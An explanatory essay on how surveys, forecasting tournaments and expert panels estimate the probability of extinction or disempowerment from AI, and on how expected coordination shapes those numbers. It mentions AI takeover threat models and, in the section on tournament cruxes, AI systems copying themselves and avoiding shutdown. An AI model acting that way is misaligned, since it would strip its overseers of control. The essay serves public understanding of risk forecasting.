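AI Impacts carried out its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The survey had 1,580 respondents, a little over half as many as in 2023 (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). About a tenth of those contacted replied, according to a Czech news article, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Among the 1,489 people who estimated the probability of extinction or permanent severe disempowerment, the median estimate was 10 percent and the mean was 18 percent.

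The newsletter writer Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more, with answers going up to 100 percent. He concludes that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there isn't one here. AI Impacts' questions also leave open whether governments will regulate AI, so some low answers may assume regulation, as one of his readers pointed out.

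The median doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18 percent, which suggests a much smaller change in how worried researchers were. Across the three 2023 wordings combined, between 46 and 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, so a shift of four percentage points was enough to double the median. The two years' figures also may not be comparable. About half of the 2023 respondents were asked the general wording, whereas the 2024 figure covers 1,489 people, or 94 percent of that year's respondents, so it probably combines several wordings.

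These answers were also 21 months old when they were published. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. AI Impacts asked a different question in 2023, and only 35 percent answered that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Neither question yields a probability, since someone who puts the risk at 2 percent might well want to slow down.

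### People who work on the risk

People who work on existential risk professionally give higher estimates. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The middle half of answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. The lowest answer was the same as the median AI researchers gave to the general wording in 2023.

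The question didn't mention AI. One respondent said most of their probability came from the effects of technological progress more broadly, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Respondents also disagreed about "disempowerment". One wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought this might not make the future bad. Some of the 25 percent therefore covers outcomes that would not be existential catastrophes.

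When the organizers published the results online, critics objected to the selection of attendees. One said the organizers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, given them memos by central figures in that cluster to read, and then presented the poll as the views of leaders in AI safety. The critic guessed that the cluster represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject. An organizer accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people with similar views, but thought many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading the memos.

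Another critic listed five groups with distinct outlooks, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought that about half of them were decently represented. Inviting more people from all five groups might not have lowered the median, because the campaigners would probably have given high answers and the academics low ones.

People who think the risk is tiny seldom choose to work on it, which makes safety specialists' high estimates hard to interpret. The estimates would be high if the arguments were weak and had persuaded only the few people who then took jobs in the field, but also if the arguments were strong and these people had studied them most carefully.

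*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a larger and somewhat broader group of specialists. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. Of its 272 experts, 99 percent had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Among those who gave an employer, 45 percent worked at universities and 4 percent at companies building the most advanced AI.

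NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports what appears to be a result from the same study. More than 270 experts estimated a 10 percent chance that AI would cause over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years if no further safeguards are introduced. The 2024 median for extinction or disempowerment was also 10 percent, but this event is far smaller, since its financial threshold is below the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

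### Before and after a talk

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares survey answers from before and after the event for 89 of the about 180 people who attended.

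The question used the general wording from 2023, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. The median answer before the talk was in the 40 to 60 percent range.

That is about ten times the researchers' median, but the two can't be compared directly. The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and the instruction made the question conditional, which by itself can raise an answer a great deal.

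The before-and-after comparison is more informative because the same people answered the same question twice. After the event, the median was in the 60 to 80 percent range. Kestin and Soares use the middle of each range, so they report a rise from 50 to 70 percent. The mean rose by only about 6 points. Fifty-four people didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median makes the change look larger than it was because it can only move in steps of about 20 points.

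| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

About an hour of argument raised many newcomers' estimates and their confidence in them. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. No comparison group heard an equally able speaker argue the other side, so the result is little evidence of whether the new estimates were more accurate. The figures in the experts' row reflect only two people.

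### Asking language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the 2023 question in its general wording. Large language models are the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kauk asked each model five times at every available reasoning-length setting and averaged the answers.

At default settings, the models' estimates had a median of 10.0 percent and a mean of 10.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers. Loss of control over AI was listed as the most likely cause in 88 percent of the answers.

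Agreement among many sources is strong evidence when their errors are independent. Language models are trained on largely overlapping text, which includes published surveys and arguments about this question. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18 percent of their explanations. Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* equally reliable estimates have errors that are correlated with each other to degree *r*, their average is worth as much as the average of

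*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent estimates. With no correlation, 241 models would count as 241. With a correlation of 0.5 they would count as about two. Nobody knows the correlation here, but it doesn't have to be very high for most of the 241 to add almost nothing. Newer models agreed even more closely than older ones, which may only mean that their training has become more similar.

The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0 percent among the cheapest models to 13.2 percent among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. This pattern doesn't look like simple copying. The higher estimates might reflect a better understanding of the risk, or they might reproduce a different part of what people have written. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes. Until someone does that, the study is better evidence about the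 answers chatbots will give their users than about the risk.

### Whether AI researchers can forecast this

The human surveys have a milder version of the same problem, because AI researchers also read one another's papers and hear the same arguments. Averages of many rough guesses can be quite accurate, as Grace and colleagues point out, but only if the errors cancel. An error that most of the field shares would stay in the average however many people answered.

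The respondents may also not be experts in the relevant sense. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the 2023 results, one commenter doubted that such a broad group were all experts, let alone experts on this question. Another replied that the survey was meant for machine learning researchers, and that they were the people who answered it.

Machine learning researchers know a lot about how AI systems work and how quickly they have been improving. But an estimate of the risk of catastrophe also depends on how companies and governments would react to warning signs, as in the later premises of Carlsmith's argument. Publishing at a machine learning conference gives researchers no special insight into those reactions.

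Grace and colleagues similarly concede that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that subject-matter experts have often forecast badly. Besides the gap between tasks and occupations, another warning sign in their results is that researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were about fourteen months apart. Some change was reasonable because ChatGPT came out in between, but a forecast that moved so far in so short a time can't have had a strong basis.

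Grace defends the surveys by noting that people used to claim nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which, if true, would have been a good reason for the public to relax. The answers show that the claim is false, even if every respondent is a poor forecaster.

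## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels find

People who answer a survey rarely hear why others disagree or find out how accurate they were. Forecasting tournaments try to fix both problems. Organizers ask participants to write down their reasons, have them argue with one another for weeks or months, and pay those who forecast well.

Paying participants for accuracy is easy when the question is about next month's inflation rate, but it doesn't work for extinction by 2100, because most participants will be dead by then, and nobody could be paid if humanity had died out. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes also scoring participants on how well they predict each other's answers, in the hope that predicting what careful people will conclude requires thinking carefully about the question. But this score also rewards participants for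 knowing what their colleagues believe, whether or not the colleagues are right.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone forecast again after more debate.

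| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% (AI experts) |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% (all fields) |
| Any cause leads to human extinction | 1% | 6% (all fields) |

Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the AI figures, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the others. The experts' 6 percent covers extinction from all causes, so the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for AI should be compared with the experts' 3 percent, which comes from only about 30 AI specialists. "Extinction" here includes a world with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

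Forecasters who gave low answers often argued that killing nearly everyone would be very hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. That argument is much weaker against a disaster that kills one person in ten. Yet the AI experts' median probability for such a disaster was almost six times the superforecasters', compared with eight times for extinction. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about something other than how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone.

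Different expectations about the pace of AI don't explain much of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts either. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI would be a cheap substitute for human labor. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times as high, down from about nine times.

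The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves. At least a tenth of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below one in five million.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to lead the two groups to a shared answer. They didn't reach one, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although it had offered them money for persuading others.

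Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that supported their existing views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be.

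However, the difference between short-range and long-range forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The mistakes about other participants' views are harder to explain without bias.

Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more mundane explanations. One doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded, and never getting to know a team of "mostly anonymous usernames". Participants also had 59 questions to discuss, so few could have spent long on AI.

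The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and the effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major threat. According to another commenter, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed for months of unusual work may also have been more open to unusual conclusions.

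Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Superforecasters scored higher than experts on these predictions, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have scored higher simply because they knew their friends' opinions.

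### Skeptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and a single subject, AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were "concerned" experts. Members of the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended the concerned group.

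Participants estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if the world's population stayed below one million, or its annual economic output stayed below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The estimates therefore exclude permanent disempowerment without extinction or such a collapse.

| Median probability | At the start | After eight weeks |
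|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The skeptics' arguments may not have caused the five-point fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Lack of effort does not explain this result. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

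The institute then looked for a disagreement about the near future that would explain the gap. It asked participants for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. For example, a concerned participant might give a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and think a certain event is 20 percent likely by 2030. The estimate would fall to 6.2 percent if the event happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't, which still averages 25 percent when weighted by the chance of each outcome. At least half of the participants in each group had a crux about as informative as this one.

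Resolving a crux can leave most of a disagreement in place, even when the answer matters to both sides. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

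The two groups were mostly waiting for different evidence. Skeptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AI systems that sought power in harmful ways, while concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment research. The prospect of their peers changing their minds also strongly influenced both groups. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague might have found new evidence.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought that powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work, was about 90 percent likely by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450.

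Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of a severe outcome from AI at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. Severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. Despite these similar figures, the groups may disagree about how bad the outcome will be as well as when it will happen. If the skeptics' 30 percent came from a constant yearly risk, about 2.7 percent would fall before 2100, more than twenty times the 0.12 percent they gave for existential catastrophe by then. They must think that the risk will rise a lot after 2100, that most severe outcomes will fall short of existential catastrophe, or both.

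The disagreement came from different starting points. Skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected people to fare badly once AI became much more capable than humans. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Someone who distrusts such arguments will give Carlsmith's premises less weight even without objecting to any specific one.

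### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known (many of the 59 topics had questions for several dates). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

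| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

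The experts clearly did better than the superforecasters on these four questions, but they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts seem to have expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

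Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and how worried they were about long-run risks, so short-run accuracy doesn't show whose estimates of extinction to trust.

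This is unsurprising, because the questions required different knowledge. Predicting a benchmark score requires a good sense of how quickly AI is improving. As with the AI researchers in the surveys, that doesn't make anyone good at predicting how companies and governments would respond to danger. Superforecasters also earned their track records mostly on questions that resolved within about two years.

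The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress still give them some reason to raise their estimates, but perhaps not by much. When they assumed that AI could replace human labor by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1 percent. To reach the AI experts' 3 percent, they would also have to change their views on what happens after such AI arrives.

Even waiting until 2100 might not settle the argument. If AI has not caused extinction by then, that will be only weak evidence for the lower forecasts, because the higher ones also called that outcome likely. A forecaster who gave extinction a 0.38 percent chance will have given 99.62 percent to what happened, and one who gave it 3 percent will have given 97 percent, so the evidence would favor the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03. For the skeptics' 0.12 percent and the concerned group's 20 percent, the factor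 would be 1.25.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The result will be better evidence of which group understands the pace of AI than of which group is right about extinction.

### Percentages and odds

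The study of college graduates that Grace and colleagues cite was part of the tournament research. The 912 graduates who answered in percentages gave median estimates of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both medians are between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The follow-up used the "1 in X" form. People from the same sample first saw ten examples, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

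| Median answer for extinction by 2100 | In percentages | As "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The AI figure fell by a factor of 600,000. The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so it doesn't show which made the difference. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader thought the format mattered most, because people usually see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery. Another thought that showing people so many tiny probabilities mattered more, and suggested repeating the "1 in X" question with common events as examples.

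Percentages don't necessarily reflect people's beliefs more accurately than odds do. People tend to overestimate the chance of rare events and to avoid answers close to 0 or 1, according to earlier research reviewed in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. Someone who believes extinction is "possible but very unlikely" might write 1 percent when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds, and feel that both express the same belief.

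The effect is probably smaller for people who have already thought about the subject. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected the tournament's experts to have more settled views and its superforecasters to handle probabilities better. But nobody had tested this on either group, and a reader replied that even a thousandfold shift would transform both groups' estimates.

Experts may also copy numbers they have seen. The tournament's background materials on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5 percent. The experts' 3 percent estimate for extinction might have been different if they had seen a different list.

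### The 2026 expert panel

In 2025 the institute began monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, whose answers it compares with those of superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Repeating the surveys lets the institute track how opinions change, and the participants' written explanations help to explain why.

In the panel's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists answered questions about AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

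| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This event would kill more than 800 million people, but the survivors could recover, so it is not the same as an existential catastrophe. The question also leaves out an AI takeover that permanently disempowers people without killing many of them. Extinction within a few years would count, so the panel's figures are an upper bound on the chance of rapid extinction, but not on the chance of existential catastrophe.

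Both rows are conditional estimates. A person who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would average the two estimates to get 6 percent by 2100. Someone who was 90 percent sure of rapid progress would get 9.2 percent.

In the panel's forecasts, rapid progress makes catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 and by 2100, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is mainly because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

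AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave the same event a median probability of 12 percent by 2100. The panel's experts gave a lower figure even when they assumed rapid progress. The two studies recruited different people, so the lower figure is not evidence that experts had become less worried.

Experts and superforecasters agreed more closely about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk therefore don't come from a general belief that AI is safe.

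Much of the difference between panels comes from how bad an event must be to count as a "catastrophe." The Delphi study set much lower thresholds for deaths and financial losses, and it also counted civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports. The experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause such a catastrophe within five years. When they assumed pragmatic precautions, only five types stayed above 10 percent, though all 24 stayed above 5 percent, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

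## How expected coordination enters the number

The Delphi experts gave lower estimates when they assumed pragmatic precautions. To combine their estimates with and without precautions into one forecast, they would also have needed to estimate the chance that people will take the precautions. Anyone who states an unconditional P(doom) has made some guess about that chance, but few say what their guess is.

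One such precaution is coordination, meaning agreement or parallel restraint among AI developers or states that changes how fast or how carefully they build advanced AI. If coordination either happens or doesn't, the unconditional estimate is

P(catastrophe) = P(coordination) × P(catastrophe given coordination) + P(no coordination) × P(catastrophe given no coordination).

This is the same calculation as the commuter's chance of missing the train, with coordination in place of oversleeping.

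### Why one person says 90 and another says 99

Suppose Ana and Ben both think an AI catastrophe is 99 percent likely without coordination and 10 percent likely with it. Ana gives coordination no chance, so she reports 99 percent. Ben gives it a 10 percent chance, so he reports about 90 percent (0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.901).

Ben's total is lower only because he has a little more faith in companies and governments. Someone who heard just the two totals might assume he had a technical reason for hope, such as a promising alignment method. Ana's zero chance of coordination is probably also rounded, since any chance up to about half a percent would still leave her total at 99.

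Ana and Ben also agree about how much coordination would reduce the risk. If coordination itself causes the reduction, each percentage point added to the chance of coordination lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.89 points for both of them. A campaign that made coordination five points more likely would therefore lower the risk by about 4.5 points by either estimate.

The gap between their totals depends on how much coordination would reduce the risk. If coordination halved the risk, from 99 to 49.5 percent, Ben would report 94 percent. If it removed the risk, he would still report 89 percent, because he thinks coordination probably won't happen.

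The calculation doesn't work in reverse. Two more people, Carla and Dan, report the same total as Ben for different reasons.

| Person | Chance of coordination | Risk with it | Risk without it | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 99% | 90% |
| Carla | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Dan | 50% | 81% | 99% | 90% |

If states signed an agreement that everyone expected to last, Ben's estimate would fall to 10 percent and Dan's to 81, while Carla's would stay at 90. If the talks collapsed for good, Ben's and Dan's estimates would both rise to 99 percent. Nobody could predict these changes from the 90 percent estimate alone.

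An estimate can therefore fall even if nobody learns anything reassuring about AI. In the adversarial collaboration, three concerned participants lowered their estimates because public attention was growing.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Coordination comes in degrees, and so do the precautions that a government or company can take alone. The formula can include a term for each possibility. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) describes five possibilities, ordered from the most political will required to the least.

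| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation allows ten years of extensive safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities |
| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then hands over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily |
| D | A small team inside a company works on the risk with limited computing power and little support from the institution |
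| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort |

He estimates a 7 percent risk of AI takeover under Plan A and a 75 percent risk under Plan E. People who accept all his risk estimates could still report total risks almost anywhere between those figures, depending on how likely they think each plan is. If Plans A and E were the only possibilities, someone who gave Plan A a 10 percent chance would report a total risk of 68 percent, and someone who gave it a 90 percent chance would report 14 percent.

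Only Plan A requires agreement between countries. Plan B depends on one government, and Plans C and D depend mainly on what happens inside one company. Much of the range from 7 to 75 percent could therefore come from how careful the leading developer is and how much time it has, even without an international agreement.

These are also estimates of takeover. Greenblatt guesses that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. If that fraction is the same under every plan, the chance of a takeover followed by extinction ranges from about 2 percent under Plan A to about 19 percent under Plan E.

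Although Plan A is the safest, Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D, where people who work at AI companies have a critical role. The total-probability formula explains how this can make sense. Suppose a research project could cut the risk by 10 percentage points under one plan only. If that plan has a 5 percent chance of being the one people follow, the project lowers the total risk by half a point. If the plan has a 40 percent chance, the project lowers it by four points. (These weights are invented.)

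The same formula can favor campaigning for Plan A. Shifting five points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the total risk by 3.4 points (0.05 × 68). Which kind of work is better depends on whether it is easier to change the politics or to make AI safer under existing politics.

### Kokotajlo's figures

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has given numbers for two of the three quantities in the formula. He leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of the future of AI. In its *AI 2040*, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything) from 2030 to 2040. The group's plan shares the name Plan A with Greenblatt's, and both include about a decade of slower development under an international agreement.

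In a podcast interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo and his coauthors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent. He also says AI systems are "more likely than not" to turn on people under current conditions, but he doesn't give a percentage.

That missing percentage affects the total more than the range he gives for the agreement. If "current conditions" covers every future without Plan A, and AI systems turning on people would be a total catastrophe, then a 50 percent risk without Plan A gives a total of 43 to 48 percent. A 90 percent risk gives 75 to 86 percent. Neither range is Kokotajlo's own estimate, and both assumptions are rough, since governments could take other precautions if Plan A failed, and an AI rebellion could fail.

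The ten-year delay also makes the choice of end date important. Someone who accepted the scenario's dates could put the risk by 2035 at almost zero with the agreement, because superintelligence wouldn't exist yet. Much of the agreement's apparent benefit would then come from moving the danger past 2035. A forecast with a later end date, or none, would also include the 15 percent.

For some people, even a large change in who controls AI makes little difference to their estimate of the risk. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or a loss of human control at 98 percent if the major AI companies kept going roughly as they had been. The commenter still put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 percent if someone discovered a very efficient algorithm for superintelligence but only the US and Chinese governments had it and both kept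 it from spreading.

This commenter wanted a complete stop to AI research, so learning that the two governments had secured the algorithm would hardly reassure them. If a question about "coordination" doesn't say what people would agree to, someone who thinks a ban would work and regulation would not could therefore give very different answers, depending on which they have in mind.

### Ord's two bullets

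Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) has one of the best-known estimates that explicitly allow for people's response to the risks. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6 from all causes, including 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. These figures reflect his expectation that people will start taking the risks seriously and make substantial efforts to reduce them.

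He thinks the total would be about twice as high under business as usual. He compares the situation to Russian roulette, with humanity heading for a turn with two bullets in the gun but probably removing one before pulling the trigger. In a gun with six chambers, that lowers the risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6.

The doubling applies to all existential risks together, so it doesn't imply that the 1 in 10 for AI would become 1 in 5. A serious response might be more effective or less effective against AI than against other threats.

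The same total can come from different beliefs about how people will respond. A risk of 1 in 3 becomes 1 in 6 if people are certain to respond and their efforts halve the risk. It also becomes 1 in 6 if there is only an even chance that they respond, but a response would remove all the risk. Ord's view is closer to a likely but partial response, since he thinks people might have time to remove the remaining risk too if they really try.

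In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord discussed how the risks had changed since he wrote *The Precipice*. He thought competition among the largest technology companies had made AI more dangerous, but he welcomed the new interest from governments, including a declaration signed by 28 countries and the European Union at a summit on AI safety in Britain. He called the overall picture "mixed" and didn't give a new number. He usually rounds his estimates to the nearest factor of ten, so even a fairly large change in how much coordination he expects might not change the number he reports.

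### The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional statement, and their full claim adds conditions. As quoted by the national security site Lawfare, they write that if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

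They don't say in that sentence how likely anyone is to build it. A reader could be 99 percent sure that the sentence is true and still put the chance of extinction from AI at around 20 percent, if that reader expected a ban or a technical barrier to leave only a 20 percent chance of anyone building such a system. A reader who was equally sure of the sentence but thought someone would almost certainly build it would report about 99 percent.

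*If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, summarizes the book's argument as "the current trajectory to superintelligent AI will kill everyone." This is close, but a trajectory can include likely changes, and AI companies will probably be using different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is about whether those techniques will still be "remotely like" the current ones.

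Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence. If the methods are always close enough to today's for the book's warning to apply, and the warning is 99 percent likely to be right, the risk is 79 percent. If half of the cases instead involve much better methods with a 20 percent risk, the total is 48 percent. Someone could give the second estimate and still agree with the book about what today's methods would do.

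States could also prevent the condition from being met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that they halt the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely, and describes a halt as the only acceptable way to address the risks of misalignment and takeover. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can therefore still see a good way for people to survive, and can report a low P(doom) if they expect states to take it.

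### Low estimates that already assume precautions

Forecasters who give a low probability of AI catastrophe may already be assuming that governments will regulate AI. A reader of Hanania's newsletter made this point, and called it obviously invalid to argue, as people sometimes do, that governments needn't regulate AI because most forecasters think catastrophe is unlikely.

Expecting coordination can greatly lower a risk estimate. Suppose a forecaster is 95 percent sure that governments will regulate AI strictly. She puts the risk at 1 percent if they do and 41 percent if they don't, so her unconditional estimate is 3 percent (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.41 = 0.03). If governments read the 3 percent, decided that the danger was small and dropped their plans to regulate, she would put the risk at 41 percent.

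Airlines would be making the same mistake if they stopped inspecting their planes because crashes are rare, since those inspections are part of the reason crashes are rare.

A low estimate counts against precautions if it would stay low without them. A person who thinks advanced AI would never seek power may put the risk below 1 percent whether or not anyone regulates AI, and would therefore see little benefit in strict rules to weigh against their drawbacks. The forecaster's 3 percent also limits the benefit of precautions beyond those she expects, because they can reduce the risk by at most 3 percentage points. To tell which case applies, a policymaker has to ask what the estimate would be without the policy in question.

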